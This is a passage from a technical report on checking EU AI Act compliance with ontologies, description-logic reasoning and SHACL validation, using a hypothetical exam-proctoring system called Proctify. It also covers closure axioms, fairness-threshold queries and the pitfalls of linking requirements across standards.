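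The result also depends on the curly brackets in the definition. VAIR's terms can be used as both classes and individuals, and the Proctify listing uses the exam-monitoring purpose as an individual. OWL 2 permits both uses of one name, but a reasoner treats them as unrelated. Without the brackets, the definition would require a purpose that is a member of the class `DetectingProhibitedBehaviourDuringTest`. The listing has no such member, so Proctify would not qualify.

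The brackets match only that exact term. If VAIR gained a narrower class for detecting phones during tests, a provider who used that class would not match the definition. A more robust approach is to create an individual for Proctify's own purpose and make it a member of the VAIR class. The definition could then omit the brackets and would also cover any narrower classes. Either approach works as long as the people who write definitions and those who describe products use the same one.

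### Five concepts for Annex III

The definition above uses two conditions besides being an AI system. Golpayegani (2025), in *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation*, set out to find the smallest set of concepts that could describe all 25 categories in Annex III and still tell them apart. She annotated each category by hand, grouped the resulting concepts and arrived at five questions:

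- In which domain does someone use the system?
- For what purpose?
- Which technical capability serves that purpose?
- Who deploys the system?
- Who is subject to it?

"Purpose" is narrower here than the Act's "intended purpose", which also covers the context and conditions of use. *To Be High-Risk, or Not To Be* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, 2023), which presented the five questions, uses the draft Act's term "user" for the organisation under whose authority a system operates. The final Act calls this organisation the "deployer". AIRO treats the AI user and the deployer as separate roles. Proctify's AI user is the instructor and its deployer is the university, so a definition that required an educational institution under `hasAIUser` would exclude Proctify.

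The table shows how Golpayegani models five of the categories. "Any" means that the definition has no condition for that concept.

| Point in Annex III | Domain | Purpose | Capability | Deployer | AI subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1(a) | Any | Any | Remote identification or biometric identification | Any | Natural person |
| 3(d) | Education | Monitoring or detecting prohibited behaviour during a test | Any | Educational or vocational training institution | Student |
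| 4(b), second part | Employment | Allocating tasks | Analysis of behaviour or personality traits | Any | Natural person or employee |
| 5(b) | Public or private service | Assessing creditworthiness or determining a credit score | Any | Any | Natural person |
| 6(e) | Law enforcement | Detecting, investigating or prosecuting criminal offences | Profiling | Law enforcement authority or its agent, or an EU body | Natural person |

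The main concept differs from row to row. Credit scoring depends mainly on its purpose, while point 1(a) depends almost entirely on a capability. Point 4(b) needs two definitions because task allocation counts only if the system analyses behaviour or personality, whereas the point's other uses, such as promotion decisions, have no such condition.

A single logical operator can also change the scope of a category. The Act's wording in point 1(a) is "remote biometric identification systems", which suggests "and", but Golpayegani's definition has "or". Her version would therefore include biometric identification that is not remote.

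Her full definition of point 3(d) is stricter than the two-condition version, and the Proctify listing does not contain enough facts to satisfy it. The listing names the deployer as `ex:university`, but no triple states that `ex:university` is an educational institution. Each extra condition helps exclude products that do not belong in a category, but it can also keep a product out when the listing omits the required fact.

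The deployer condition may also be too narrow. Point 3(d) covers tests "in the context of or within" educational institutions. That wording might cover a commercial testing company that used Proctify to run a university's entrance exam, but the company would not match a definition that requires the deployer to be such an institution.

Golpayegani repeated her analysis on five versions of the Act, from the Commission's 2021 proposal to the final text, and each time the five concepts were enough to separate the Annex III categories. The legal analysis *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) also uses the structure.

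The structure does not cover the whole Act. When Golpayegani applied it to toys and medical devices, two kinds of regulated product in Annex I, she had to add a concept for the form in which the system reaches the market. Her model of the prohibited practices uses eight concepts, including the data, the place of use and the impact. The ADAPT Centre built its free online checklist, *Is My AI System High-Risk?*, on the five questions, so it tells users to rule out a prohibited practice before they start. For Proctify, that includes checking for emotion recognition.

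### Why a missing control is not a violation

Description logic makes the open-world assumption, under which an unrecorded fact is unknown rather than false. This suits a product under development, because a supplier may not yet have delivered its test results. It can also give a rule an effect its writer did not intend.

Suppose a modeller tries to require controls with this inclusion:

```
AISystem  included in  (hasRiskControl some RiskControl)
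```

The provider of Proctify has recorded no controls. Given that Proctify is an AI system and that every AI system has a control, a reasoner infers that Proctify has an unnamed control and reports no error. Krötzsch and colleagues give a similar example, in which an ontology states that Julia has at least three children but names only John. The statements are consistent because the other children may exist without being named.

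The modeller could drop the inclusion and define the violation as a class instead:

```
UncontrolledSystem  equivalent to
    AISystem and not (hasRiskControl some RiskControl)
```

Proctify still does not appear in this class, because the reasoner would first have to rule out every situation in which Proctify has a control, and it cannot do so from an empty record.

A closure axiom supplies the missing information by stating that a list is complete. *Extensible Knowledge Representation* (2011) includes a special statement to record that all the values of a relation are known. In OWL 2, a modeller can write the axiom with `only`. If Proctify has no controls, the axiom makes it a member of `hasRiskControl only Nothing`, where `Nothing` is the class with no members. The reasoner can then infer that Proctify is an uncontrolled system.

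Closure is harder when the list contains something. Suppose the provider has recorded bias testing and nothing else, and the rule requires a human oversight measure. The closure axiom is now:

```
proctify  a  (hasRiskControl only {bias_testing})
```

This is not enough to show a violation, because the reasoner cannot infer that bias testing is not a human oversight measure. The modeller has to state that too.

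Closure axioms can also become outdated. Suppose an engineer later adds `dataset_diversification` as a control but forgets to update the axiom. The axiom allows only one control, and description logic does not assume that different names refer to different things, so the reasoner infers that dataset diversification and bias testing are the same control. If the ontology states that they are different, the reasoner finds a contradiction instead.

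Someone therefore has to confirm that each list is complete, and confirm it again whenever the product changes. SHACL validators avoid most of this work by treating anything missing from the data as nonexistent, which is one reason Golpayegani wrote her rules for Annex III as SHACL shapes.

### Disjointness and domain axioms

A reasoner detects an error only if the error contradicts something in the ontology. Suppose that one team at the company records `bias_testing` as a control, and another team enters it as a risk by mistake. Nothing in description logic prevents an individual from belonging to two classes, so the reasoner accepts bias testing as both. To expose the mistake, the ontology needs a disjointness axiom:

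```
(Risk and RiskControl)  included in  Nothing
```

With this axiom, the two records contradict each other, and a consistency check fails.

A successful consistency check is therefore more informative when the ontology is stricter. An ontology that builds its classes with only `and` and `some` and has no disjointness axioms will always pass, however many mistakes its facts contain.

Golpayegani and colleagues left some pairs of classes without disjointness axioms because the classes can share individuals. For example, a university that built a proctoring tool and used it in its own exams could be both the provider and the deployer. An axiom separating those two classes would make an accurate record inconsistent. But omitting the axiom for pairs that cannot overlap gives up an easy way to catch errors.

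Domain axioms can mislead people who are used to databases. A domain axiom for `hasRisk` might look like this:

```
(hasRisk some Thing)  included in  AISystem
```

`Thing` is the class of everything, so the axiom means that anything with a risk is an AI system. If an employee records that the university has a risk of being sued, a database with an equivalent constraint would reject the entry, because a university is not an AI system. A reasoner would instead infer that the university is an AI system. Krötzsch and colleagues describe confusing axioms with constraints as a very common source of modelling errors.

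The wrong type can lead to further wrong inferences. If another axiom states that every AI system has a provider, the reasoner will also infer that the university has one. The domain axiom can help to expose the error, but only if the ontology also declares AI systems and organisations disjoint, so that the reasoner detects an inconsistency.

AIRO gives `hasRisk` no domain, which keeps the relation flexible. With the axiom above, attaching the darker-skin risk to Proctify's training data would lead the reasoner to infer that the dataset is an AI system. Omitting the domain avoids that false inference, but it also means the reasoner cannot flag a risk attached to the wrong kind of thing.

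### The cost of a richer logic

Each operator lets a modeller express more, but some combinations make reasoning much slower. EL is a small description logic that has `and` and `some` but lacks `or`, `not` and `only`. A reasoner can complete the standard EL tasks in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the ontology's size. If that power were three, doubling the size would multiply the time by about eight.

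Larger logics have much longer worst-case reasoning times. According to Krisnadhi and Hitzler, the worst case is exponential for ALC, a logic with all the operators in the table except the curly brackets. For SROIQ, the logic behind OWL 2, it is doubly exponential, growing like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the input. That expression is about 4 billion when n is 5 and about 18 billion billion when n is 6.

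Real ontologies rarely come near these limits, and Krisnadhi and Hitzler consider the leading reasoners mature enough for industrial use. AIRO and VAIR together have fewer than 500 classes, so reasoning speed is unlikely to be a problem for a provider with a single product. It could matter to a regulator with records for thousands of products, or to a company that wants an answer each time an engineer changes a file.

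An extended version of EL can sort products into Annex III categories, but proving the absence of a control in the way shown above requires a richer logic. The extended version allows curly brackets, disjointness axioms and domain axioms, and reasoning in it still takes polynomial time. The two-condition definition of an exam-monitoring system fits within it. Golpayegani's fuller definition contains "or", but a modeller can replace that definition with several inclusions, one for each combination of alternatives, any of which is enough to put a product in the category. The closure axioms and the definition of an uncontrolled system do not fit, because they need `only` and `not`.

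SNOMED CT, a large terminology for health records, is a precedent in medicine for accepting the restrictions. *Analysing Syntactic Regularities and Irregularities in SNOMED-CT* (Mikroyannidi, Stevens and colleagues, 2012) notes that the terminology deliberately uses extended EL to keep reasoning efficient. This report has not reviewed studies that use description logic to check policies under the GDPR.

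### Limits on comparing numbers

OWL 2 can attach numbers to individuals and compare a number with a fixed limit. A modeller could define a class of systems whose false-alarm rate is above 5 percent for at least one group. A reasoner would put Proctify in that class if someone had recorded a rate of 9 percent for students with the darkest skin. OWL 2 EL, the web version of the fast logic, leaves out even these comparisons.

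Standard OWL 2 has no arithmetic and no general way to test whether one recorded number is larger than another. This is a serious limitation for risk management, because a reasoner cannot multiply a probability of 0.02 by a severity score of 4. The modeller can instead use named levels and write an axiom for each combination, such as one that classifies every risk that is both `Likely` and `Severe` as a priority risk. With five levels each for likelihood and severity, a complete table takes 25 axioms. The names do not encode that `Likely` is higher than `Rare`, so the reasoner cannot fill in a combination that the modeller forgot.

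Fairness thresholds usually limit how far apart two measurements can be. Proctify's two-point limit, for example, applies to the difference between a group's false-alarm rate and the overall rate. A separate program must calculate and record this difference before a reasoner can compare it with the limit. If an engineer retrains the model and the program does not run again, the reasoner will keep using the old difference.

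## How constraint checks test evidence against requirements

A reasoner needs a closure axiom before it can report that Proctify lacks a control, and it cannot subtract one error rate from another. A SHACL validator has neither limitation, because it treats anything missing from the data as absent and its shapes can contain queries that count, subtract and compare.

### The parts of a shape

A shape has a target and one or more constraints, and the validator produces a report on them. *AICat* (2025), a proposal for cataloguing AI systems, gives a minimal example that requires every AI system to have a provider:

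```
:AIProviderShape  a  sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetClass  airo:AISystem ;
    sh:property [
        sh:path      airo:isProvidedBy ;
        sh:minCount  1 ] .
```

The target selects the things to test, called focus nodes. Here they are all the members of `airo:AISystem`. According to documentation from the Swiss Personalized Health Network (SPHN), a shape can also target one named node, or every subject or object of a given relation. A shape for risks could therefore target every object of a `hasRisk` relation, even if nobody recorded that object as a risk.

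The validator applies the constraint to each focus node separately. The path identifies the relation to follow, and `sh:minCount 1` requires that relation to have at least one value. Other constraints can require a value to belong to a class, to have a data type such as a date, or to equal a fixed term.

The report shows whether the graph conforms and lists every failure with its focus node, a severity and a message. A shape's author can set the severity to violation, warning or info. *AICat* proposes using shapes to separate mandatory information from recommended and optional information, but does not yet do so because there are no guidelines on this for the AI Act.

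### The missing oversight record

The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A shape for this could look for at least one control of the right kind:

```
ex:OversightShape  a  sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetClass  airo:AISystem ;
    sh:property [
        sh:path                 airo:hasRiskControl ;
        sh:qualifiedValueShape  [ sh:class ex:HumanOversightMeasure ] ;
        sh:qualifiedMinCount    1 ;
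        sh:message  "No human oversight measure recorded." ] .
```

The short Proctify listing has one control, `ex:bias_testing`, and no triple placing it in the oversight class. The validator counts zero oversight measures where the shape requires one, so it reports a violation:

```
focus node   ex:proctify
path         airo:hasRiskControl
severity     Violation
message      No human oversight measure recorded.
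```

A reasoner would report no error from the same facts. The validator doesn't need anyone to state that the list of controls is complete or that bias testing is not a form of oversight.

However, the violation concerns only the record. In the description of Proctify, an instructor reviews the alarms and the provider assigns expert human proctors, but the short listing omits both. The report correctly identifies this gap in the listing, which is enough for a documentation check, where the remedy is to add the missing record. But an inspector could not treat the report as proof that nobody supervises the exams.

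### Shapes for prohibited and high-risk uses

Golpayegani used her five concepts to write a shape for each Annex III category. *Semantic Patterns of Prohibited AI Systems in the EU AI Act* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, 2025) takes the same approach to the practices that Article 5 bans. A validator gives details only when something fails, so both sets of shapes put the description of the regulated use inside `sh:not`. A system that matches the description then fails the shape, and the message names the clause.

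A "violation" of an Annex III shape therefore means that the system is potentially high-risk, which is legal. If a company added these violations to those from its documentation shapes, the total would be meaningless.

The shape for Article 5(1)(a), on manipulation, has the most conditions. It checks whether the system uses a deceptive technique on a person or group and has a risk that impairs someone's decision-making and leads to serious harm. The example, taken from the Commission's guidelines, is a chatbot that impersonates a friend to scam people. Its record classifies impersonation as a deceptive technique, the victim's transfer of money as impaired decision-making, and the financial loss as a harm of extremely high severity.

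Two of the modelling choices affect which systems match. The Act covers systems with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, but the shape checks only for the effect, because providers rarely state such an objective. The shape also represents the Act's requirement of "significant harm" as the single value `ExtremelyHighSeverity`. A record with slightly lower severity would not match, even if a court would call the harm significant. The researchers acknowledge that these conditions need legal interpretation and that lawyers should review their reading of the Act.

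The shapes as printed also give wrong answers for some records. The constraint `sh:class` tests every value in the record, and it passes when there are no values to test. A record that states only that something is an AI system therefore passes all the conditions inside `sh:not`, and the validator reports the system both as prohibited manipulation and as a high-risk police profiling tool under point 6(e). More worryingly, the shapes can miss systems they should report. If a real profiling tool has two purposes, detecting crimes and training officers, the second purpose fails the test and the tool is not reported as high-risk. Proctify has three purposes, only one of which is the VAIR term for exam monitoring, so a shape for point 3(d) written this way would miss it.

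Golpayegani tested each Annex III shape on two synthetic descriptions, one that met the conditions and one that did not. Such a pair can omit a blank record or a second purpose. Replacing the constraint with a qualified count, as in the oversight shape above, would correct both errors.

Golpayegani and colleagues also wrote the Article 5(1)(a) conditions as an if-then rule in another language, N3, partly because the nested shape is hard to read. The N3 rule requires at least one match for each condition and ignores extra values, so it avoids both mistakes. The shape and the rule therefore give different results for a blank record.

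Keeping the rules in separate files lets users test one product description against several versions of the law. Golpayegani encoded Annex III both as the Council of the EU proposed it during the negotiations and as it was finally adopted. Before amending the annex, the Commission could use the same method to see which existing products a change would affect. The published shapes for Article 5 cover the original eight prohibitions, so someone would have to write another shape for the ban on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material.

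### Counting and comparing dates

Many legal limits concern percentages or periods of time. In *Compliance checking in the energy domain via W3C standards*, Anim, Robaldo and Wyner found that OWL inferences and SHACL shapes could not express some of these limits. They later combined SHACL with SPARQL, the W3C's query language for graphs, in *A SHACL-Based Approach for Enhancing Automated Compliance Checking with RDF Data* (2024).

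One of their shapes targets time intervals and contains a query that matches any start date later than the end date. The validator runs the query for each interval and reports a violation for every result. This shape did not strictly need a query, because SHACL has a built-in constraint for comparing two dates on the same record. Another of their shapes does need one, because it checks that an employee's role began no earlier than the employment, and those dates belong to separate records.

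The case study is a Ghanaian regulation on oil companies. Ghanaians must make up at least 30 percent of a company's managers in its first five years in the country, 50 to 60 percent in the next five, and 70 to 80 percent after that. Checking compliance requires a series of rules that add new facts to the graph. The program calculates how long the company has existed in Ghana, counts its managers, counts the Ghanaians among them, and compares the two counts.

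The test used two real companies, ENI and Tullow, with four invented managers each. ENI had been in Ghana for six years and had one Ghanaian manager, so it fell short of the 50 percent minimum. Tullow had been there for 16 years, and three of its four managers were Ghanaian. The program flagged both companies, even though Tullow's 75 percent met the 70 percent minimum.

The reason is a condition that Anim and colleagues added. While formalising the regulation, they noticed a loophole that would let a company promote Ghanaian employees the day before the annual filing window and demote them the day after. They recommended that parliament count only people who had been managers for at least six months, and they built this into the program. Tullow's three invented managers had all started too recently, so the program flagged the company for breaking a condition that is not in the law.

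Another problem arose when a company had no eligible managers to count. The query that counts Ghanaian managers returns a number only for companies with at least one match, so it returned nothing for Tullow. Because the final comparison needs a number, it would have skipped Tullow without raising a flag. The researchers added a rule that enters a zero when no count exists.

### Looking for actions that did not happen

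A program can also run queries directly, without SHACL. *DAOnt* (Leyva-Sánchez, Linde and colleagues, 2025) does this for the EU Data Act, which gives people and companies rights to data from connected products. Its ontology covers 18 articles, and it provides compliance queries for three provisions: a user's right to data, an exception for trade secrets, and a ban on public bodies using the data to develop competing products.

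In one example, a smartwatch owner named Charlie asks the manufacturer for his health data and receives nothing. The query finds his request and the company that holds the data, then uses `FILTER NOT EXISTS` to return the company as a violator if the graph contains no data-provision action. This is another closed-world check, and it suits a law that companies can break by failing to act.

The condition is too loose as printed, because it checks only whether the company has ever provided any data. If the company had sent another customer their own data, the query would no longer report that it had failed Charlie. The query needs to link the data provided to Charlie's data, just as a rule about Proctify's darker-skin risk needs to link the control to that risk. The query also contains no dates, so a request made a minute ago would produce the same result as one made last year, even though the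 Data Act requires access "without undue delay".

Leyva-Sánchez and colleagues leave it to people or language models to judge whether a delay is undue and whether two products compete. For example, the query about public bodies searches for an action already labelled `UseDataToDevelopCompetingProduct`. Whoever attached that label made the difficult legal judgement, which the automated check does not test.

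The program took milliseconds to process six synthetic contracts, which covered compliant and non-compliant behaviour in each setting. Consultation with lawyers and companies was still under way, and early feedback was that people without technical training found the system hard to use.

### A record for every decision

A description of Proctify can show that the provider planned to have an instructor review alarms. It cannot show whether anyone reviewed a particular alarm. Sharma and Kunkel (2026), in *Ontological Knowledge Blocks*, describe a system that checks a separate record for each decision. Their example is an AI scheduler that divides computing time on graphics processors, measured in GPU-hours, between research groups. The process has four steps:

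1. Compliance staff write each obligation as a short structured record and approve it. The record names the class to test, the relation or query to use, the severity and the message.
2. A compiler turns the record into a SHACL shape. The same record always produces the same shape.
3. For each decision, the AI service produces an evidence graph. It contains the allocations, a usage log with a timestamp, a link to an explanation, and links to the activity and model behind the decision.
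4. A profile selects the shapes to apply, and the validator tests the evidence graph against them.

A knowledge block packages obligations with their vocabulary, shapes, required evidence and provenance links (records of where something came from). Combining two blocks gives the union of their contents. A company can therefore change the applicable rules by switching profiles, without changing the AI service. The compiler doesn't interpret the law, so if staff misread an article, it reproduces their mistake every time.

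Sharma and Kunkel built two prototypes. The first has three profiles (accountability, fairness and transparency, and both combined), and they ran each profile on four cases. The second has profiles named after jurisdictions, and they ran each of these on three cases. Of the 24 runs, 12 passed and 12 failed.

| Profile | Runs | Failed runs | Violations | Median time (ms) | Slowest run (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
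| Accountability | 4 | 1 | 1 | 14.6 | 33.0 |
| Fairness | 4 | 2 | 2 | 58.7 | 270.4 |
| Combined | 4 | 3 | 3 | 61.1 | 100.3 |
| EU | 3 | 2 | 3 | 15.4 | 31.7 |
| US | 3 | 1 | 1 | 14.9 | 19.0 |
| China | 3 | 1 | 1 | 14.9 | 19.2 |
| EU with fairness | 3 | 2 | 4 | 61.6 | 248.1 |

A decision with no explanation passed the US and China profiles but failed the two EU profiles, because only the EU profiles required an explanation. The paper also emphasises that the combined profile found exactly as many violations as the accountability and fairness profiles together. The totals had to match, because the combined profile consists of the shapes from the other two. The match is a useful test of the software, but it does not show how well the shapes represent the law.

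The paper's abstract reports validation times of 12.6 to 100.3 milliseconds, but the slowest runs took 248.1 and 270.4 milliseconds. Sharma and Kunkel attribute the 270.4-millisecond result to variation between single runs in a small sample. Even that delay would hardly matter for a scheduler that takes seconds to make a decision. However, each evidence graph has only about twenty triples, and they have not yet tested the system on thousands of decisions.

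The accuracy results are weaker evidence than the timings. Sharma and Kunkel wrote the failure cases by hand, all for the scheduler, and each case in the first prototype breaks one known rule. The tests show that the shapes detect the faults they were designed to detect, but not how many faults they would miss in the logs of a working service, or whether the approach transfers to credit scoring or medicine.

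### A fairness limit in numbers

The fairness shape uses a query to compare the GPU-hours that two groups receive, *a* and *b*:

|*a* − *b*| / max(*a*, *b*)

The check measures the gap between two groups' allocations as a share of the larger one. If one group gets 100 GPU-hours and the other gets 70, the result is 30/100, or 0.30. The decision fails because this is above the 0.20 threshold used in the test cases. With 100 and 80 hours, the result is exactly 0.20 and the decision passes, because the query reports only values above the threshold.

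Another reasonable formula could reverse the verdict. Dividing the 30-hour gap by the total of 170 hours gives 0.18, which is below the threshold. Group size might matter too. If the first group has ten researchers and the second has seven, both groups get ten hours per person and there is no gap.

The choice would matter just as much for Proctify. Suppose its false-alarm rate is 0.1 percent for one group and 0.2 percent for another. The scheduler's formula gives 0.50, which clearly fails, but the difference of 0.1 percentage points is well within the two-point limit.

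Sharma and Kunkel chose the formula as an illustration and say that choosing a metric is a governance decision. A more serious weakness is that the query reads the threshold from the evidence graph, which the AI service produces. One test case allocates 200 hours to one group and 50 to the other, for a result of 0.75. That fails against the threshold of 0.20, but would have passed if the service had written 0.80 into its evidence. Another shape checks that a threshold is present, but unless someone also caps its value, a service could declare a threshold of 1, which no result can exceed. The threshold belongs in the obligation record, where compliance staff would have to approve any change.

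### Passing without a test

If a shape's target matches nothing, the shape produces no violations. The validator then reports that the graph conforms, just as it would if it had tested a thousand records and all had passed.

A mismatched class name can let a decision pass without being checked. One of the scheduler's shapes targets the class `ex:Activity` and requires the activity behind each decision to link to the model it used. In the test cases, every activity belongs to both `ex:Activity` and `prov:Activity`, the corresponding class in the W3C's provenance vocabulary, so the shape catches the case with the missing link. If a programmer recorded that activity only as a `prov:Activity`, the shape would have no focus node to check, and the decision would pass with the link still missing. Sharma and Kunkel recognise this risk and plan an automatic check that the names in the shapes match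 those in the data.

A query can also fail silently even when it has a focus node. The fairness query needs both allocations and a threshold, and it returns no violation if any of them is missing. It would also return none if a service recorded "200 hours" as text, because SPARQL cannot subtract text and drops the result. Other shapes must therefore check that all three values exist and are numbers before anyone can rely on the fairness result.

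Two simple precautions would catch most of these errors. The operator can have the validator count the focus nodes for each shape and treat an unexpected zero as a failure. The operator can also regularly submit a record with a known fault, in the same format the live service uses, and check that the right shape reports it.

### False records and inadequate documents

Even when a shape tests the right node, it tests only the value recorded there, which may be wrong. Sharma and Kunkel criticise ordinary compliance documents for recording claims without verifying evidence. Their evidence graphs are far more detailed than such documents, but they still consist of claims by the service under examination. If a fault in the scheduler's logging code recorded 110 GPU-hours for a group that had received 50, the fairness check would pass. The researchers keep checksums of the evidence files, which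 can reveal changes made to a file after it was stored but not errors it already contained.

Comparing records from independent sources would help with this. For example, the computing centre's accounting system could confirm how many hours each group used. For Proctify, the university's exam records could show whether an instructor was on duty when the software recorded a human review.

A document can also be genuine but inadequate. The scheduler's evidence includes a web address for the explanation of each decision, but a SHACL validator does not open the page, so the explanation could be blank, concern another decision or be impossible for a researcher to understand. A shape can require more detail, such as a reviewer's name and the time spent on each of Proctify's alarms. That could flag an instructor who dismissed 40 alarms in a minute, but an instructor who spent 30 seconds on each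 alarm and always trusted the software would pass.

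## Linking hazards, controls and clauses across frameworks

A shape can require every hazard in Proctify's record to link to a control, and every control to link to an article of the AI Act. The validator checks that these links exist. The meaning of each link determines whether they support a conclusion about compliance, and a vague relation such as "maps to" can stand for several quite different claims.

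### Four different claims

| Link | Proctify example | What follows if the link is true | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control mitigates hazard | Adding videos of dark-skinned students reduces the gap in the training data | The hazard is smaller than it was | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Control satisfies requirement | Bias testing fulfils a company rule to test each release | The company has met that rule | Whether the hazard is any smaller |
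| Standard supports clause | A standard on training data covers part of Article 10 | Conforming to the standard is evidence for that part, and may have legal weight | Whether the product meets the rest of the article |
| Term corresponds to term | "User" in the draft Act corresponds to "deployer" in the final one | A search for either term should include the other | Whether the two terms carry the same duties |

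A control can satisfy a requirement without mitigating anything. If a bias test finds a five-point gap in false alarms and the engineers file the report but change nothing, they have met a rule that requires testing, and students face the same risk as before. Conversely, an engineer who collects better videos but documents nothing has reduced the hazard and may have broken a documentation rule.

Applying a control does not make it effective either. Suppose the provider adds videos of dark-skinned students, all filmed in brightly lit rooms, while most of the false alarms occur in dim ones. The false-alarm rate for these students stays at 9 percent. If it fell to 7 percent while the overall rate stayed at 4, the control would mitigate the hazard, but the three-point gap would still exceed the provider's own limit of two.

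A single triple has no room for these distinctions. The modeller can instead give the claim a node of its own and attach the details to it:

```
ex:claim_12  a  ex:MitigationClaim ;
    ex:control       ex:dataset_diversification ;
    ex:hazard        ex:few_dark_skinned_faces ;
    ex:status        ex:Applied ;
    ex:evidence      ex:bias_test_march ;
    ex:modelVersion  ex:model_v3 .
```

A shape could now require test evidence for every claim with the status `Effective`. After a model update, the model version shows which claims to retest.

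### From the training videos to Article 10

A graph could connect the shortage of dark-skinned faces to the Act in three steps, by way of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI:

```
ex:few_dark_skinned_faces  ex:isAddressedBy  ex:bias_testing
ex:bias_testing            ex:satisfies      iso42001:A.6.2.4
iso42001:A.6.2.4           ex:supports       aiact:Article_10
```

Control A.6.2.4 in the standard requires an organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates an AI system. Article 10 of the Act concerns data and requires the provider, among other things, to examine its datasets for biases likely to lead to discrimination and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them.

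All three triples are defensible on a generous reading, but each omits something. Bias testing can reveal the effect of the missing faces but does not supply them. The ISO control lets the organisation choose the test, so a comparison of men and women would satisfy it as well as a comparison by skin tone. A company can also exclude the control if it justifies the exclusion. Article 10 requires mitigation as well as detection, so a documented test meets only part of the requirement.

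A program that interpreted this path as "Article 10 satisfied" would approve Proctify even if the provider had not collected one new video. The mistake is easy to build into an ontology, because OWL 2 has property chains, which derive one relation from a sequence of others. This one is safe:

```
satisfies  followed by  supports   implies   isRelevantTo
```

A reasoner infers from this rule that bias testing is relevant to Article 10, and an auditor who looks up the article will find the test report. If the modeller had put `satisfies` after "implies", the reasoner would falsely conclude, for every product in the graph, that bias testing satisfies Article 10.

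A more accurate record would link the dataset diversification directly to both the hazard and Article 10, without going through the standard, and attach the bias test as evidence of whether the diversification worked. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) derives a list of risk sources from the Act's high-risk requirements, which can be used to make such direct links. The list is meant as a benchmark for existing taxonomies, and a taxonomy that omits one of its risk sources has a legally significant gap.

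Links from a requirement to a way of checking it are harder to find in law. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) pairs the Act's requirements with verification activities and traces each pair to a source. Most of the sources are non-binding, and where guidance and standards did not specify a technical procedure, the paper draws on the scientific literature. A graph of these pairs should therefore record the type of source for each one, because a provider who runs a fairness test from a research paper gets no legal presumption of conformity, however good the test is.

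Evaluations of links also tend to check only part of the chain. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) reports an evaluation of TERE4AI, a tool that writes requirements for a given system and cites provisions of the Act for each. Experts compared each requirement with the wording of the provisions it cited, but did not rate whether the tool had chosen the right provisions or missed others. They also did not check the links to code. Five of the 18 requirements sampled for a hiring tool named Python files, but no expert opened them.

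### How one loose link spreads

SKOS, the W3C standard for taxonomies, has several relations for linking terms in different vocabularies. The strongest is `exactMatch`, which works in both directions and is transitive: if A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, then A exactly matches C. Suppose three people each add one link about the word "risk":

```
aiact:Risk      skos:exactMatch  iso23894:Risk
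iso23894:Risk   skos:exactMatch  iso31073:Risk
iso31073:Risk   skos:exactMatch  company:RegisterRisk
```

The top link is only approximate, because the Act defines risk in terms of harm and ISO/IEC 23894 defines it as the effect of uncertainty. Even if the other two links are correct, since the company copied ISO's definition into its risk register, a program will still infer that the Act's concept exactly matches the company's. A query for risks under Article 9 will then return the register's entry "loss of the university contract", although nobody compared the register with the Act.

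The damage from a false match grows with the size of the vocabularies. Terms joined by exact matches form a cluster in which every term matches every other. One false match between a cluster of *m* terms and a cluster of *n* terms therefore creates *m* × *n* false pairs, so joining clusters of five and eight terms creates 40.

The weaker relation `closeMatch` is not transitive, so a program cannot infer further matches by chaining these links. The Eticas auditors made the cautious choice when they marked their links to MIT's categories as close, but someone then has to enter each useful indirect match by hand.

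Ordinary mistakes also accumulate along a chain, even when none of its relations is transitive. If each link has a 90 percent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that every link is right is about 73 percent for three links (0.9³) and about 35 percent for ten.

Independence is a strong assumption. If one person misunderstood the standard and made all the links in the Proctify chain, the errors would probably occur together. The chance that all three links are right ranges from 70 percent, if the errors never coincide, to 90 percent, if they always do. Even if all three are right, the chain may not support the conclusion someone wants to draw, as the path to Article 10 shows.

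### TAIR and the comparison of requirements

The Trustworthy AI Requirements ontology (TAIR) represents the requirements of a law and of a standard in the same format, so that people can compare them one by one. It is the work of Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis (2024), in *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements*. They applied it to a draft of the AI Act and to the template that ISO uses for its management system standards, including ISO/IEC 42001. The process runs as follows:

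1. Find the clauses that contain "shall" or "shall not", and split them into atomic requirements, which cannot be divided further. A clause that told a provider to test a system and keep the results would become two requirements.
2. Collect the terms that the document defines, such as "provider" and "training data", as concepts.
3. If a requirement depends on a term that the document does not define, record the term as a lexical entry.
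4. Link each requirement to the terms it uses and to related requirements in the other document, and publish the graph for others to query.

The researchers extracted 118 requirements from the provisions on providers of high-risk systems. They linked the requirements to 46 concepts defined in Article 3 and recorded 23 lexical entries.

The lexical entries show where a mapping may depend on a guess. One entry is "residual risk". If a standard defines that term and the Act does not, someone has to decide whether the legislators meant the same thing. "Risk" was also a lexical entry, but the final Act defines it, so a mapper working from the current text would have to move it to the defined concepts and check every requirement that uses it. Hernandez and colleagues planned to repeat the extraction with the final text.

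TAIR also provides for partial mappings, where two requirements cover the same subject but define a concept differently or differ in how strict they are. In standards, "shall" expresses a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. If the Act required Proctify's provider to test for bias and a standard only recommended it, the provider could conform to the standard without running a test. If instead the Act recommended the test and the standard required it, conforming to the standard would do more than the Act requires. The link therefore needs a direction as well as a label such as "partial".

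The researchers used SKOS for the terms because it makes few formal commitments, which they judged appropriate for a field with many competing models of trustworthy AI and few worked examples. As a result, TAIR can list the parts of a standard related to an article for a person to read, but a reasoner cannot use the list to derive that the provider has complied.

The evaluation of TAIR used OOPS!, the scanner for design mistakes that Golpayegani and colleagues later ran on AIRO. It found only minor problems, such as relations without a named inverse, but it does not check whether requirements are linked to the right clauses. Hernandez and colleagues also do not report how many of the 118 requirements have a counterpart in the ISO template, so their results do not establish how much of the Act a company covers by following ISO. The template contains only the text common to all management systems,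 so the mapping excludes the Proctify chain's control on verifying AI systems, which is specific to ISO/IEC 42001.

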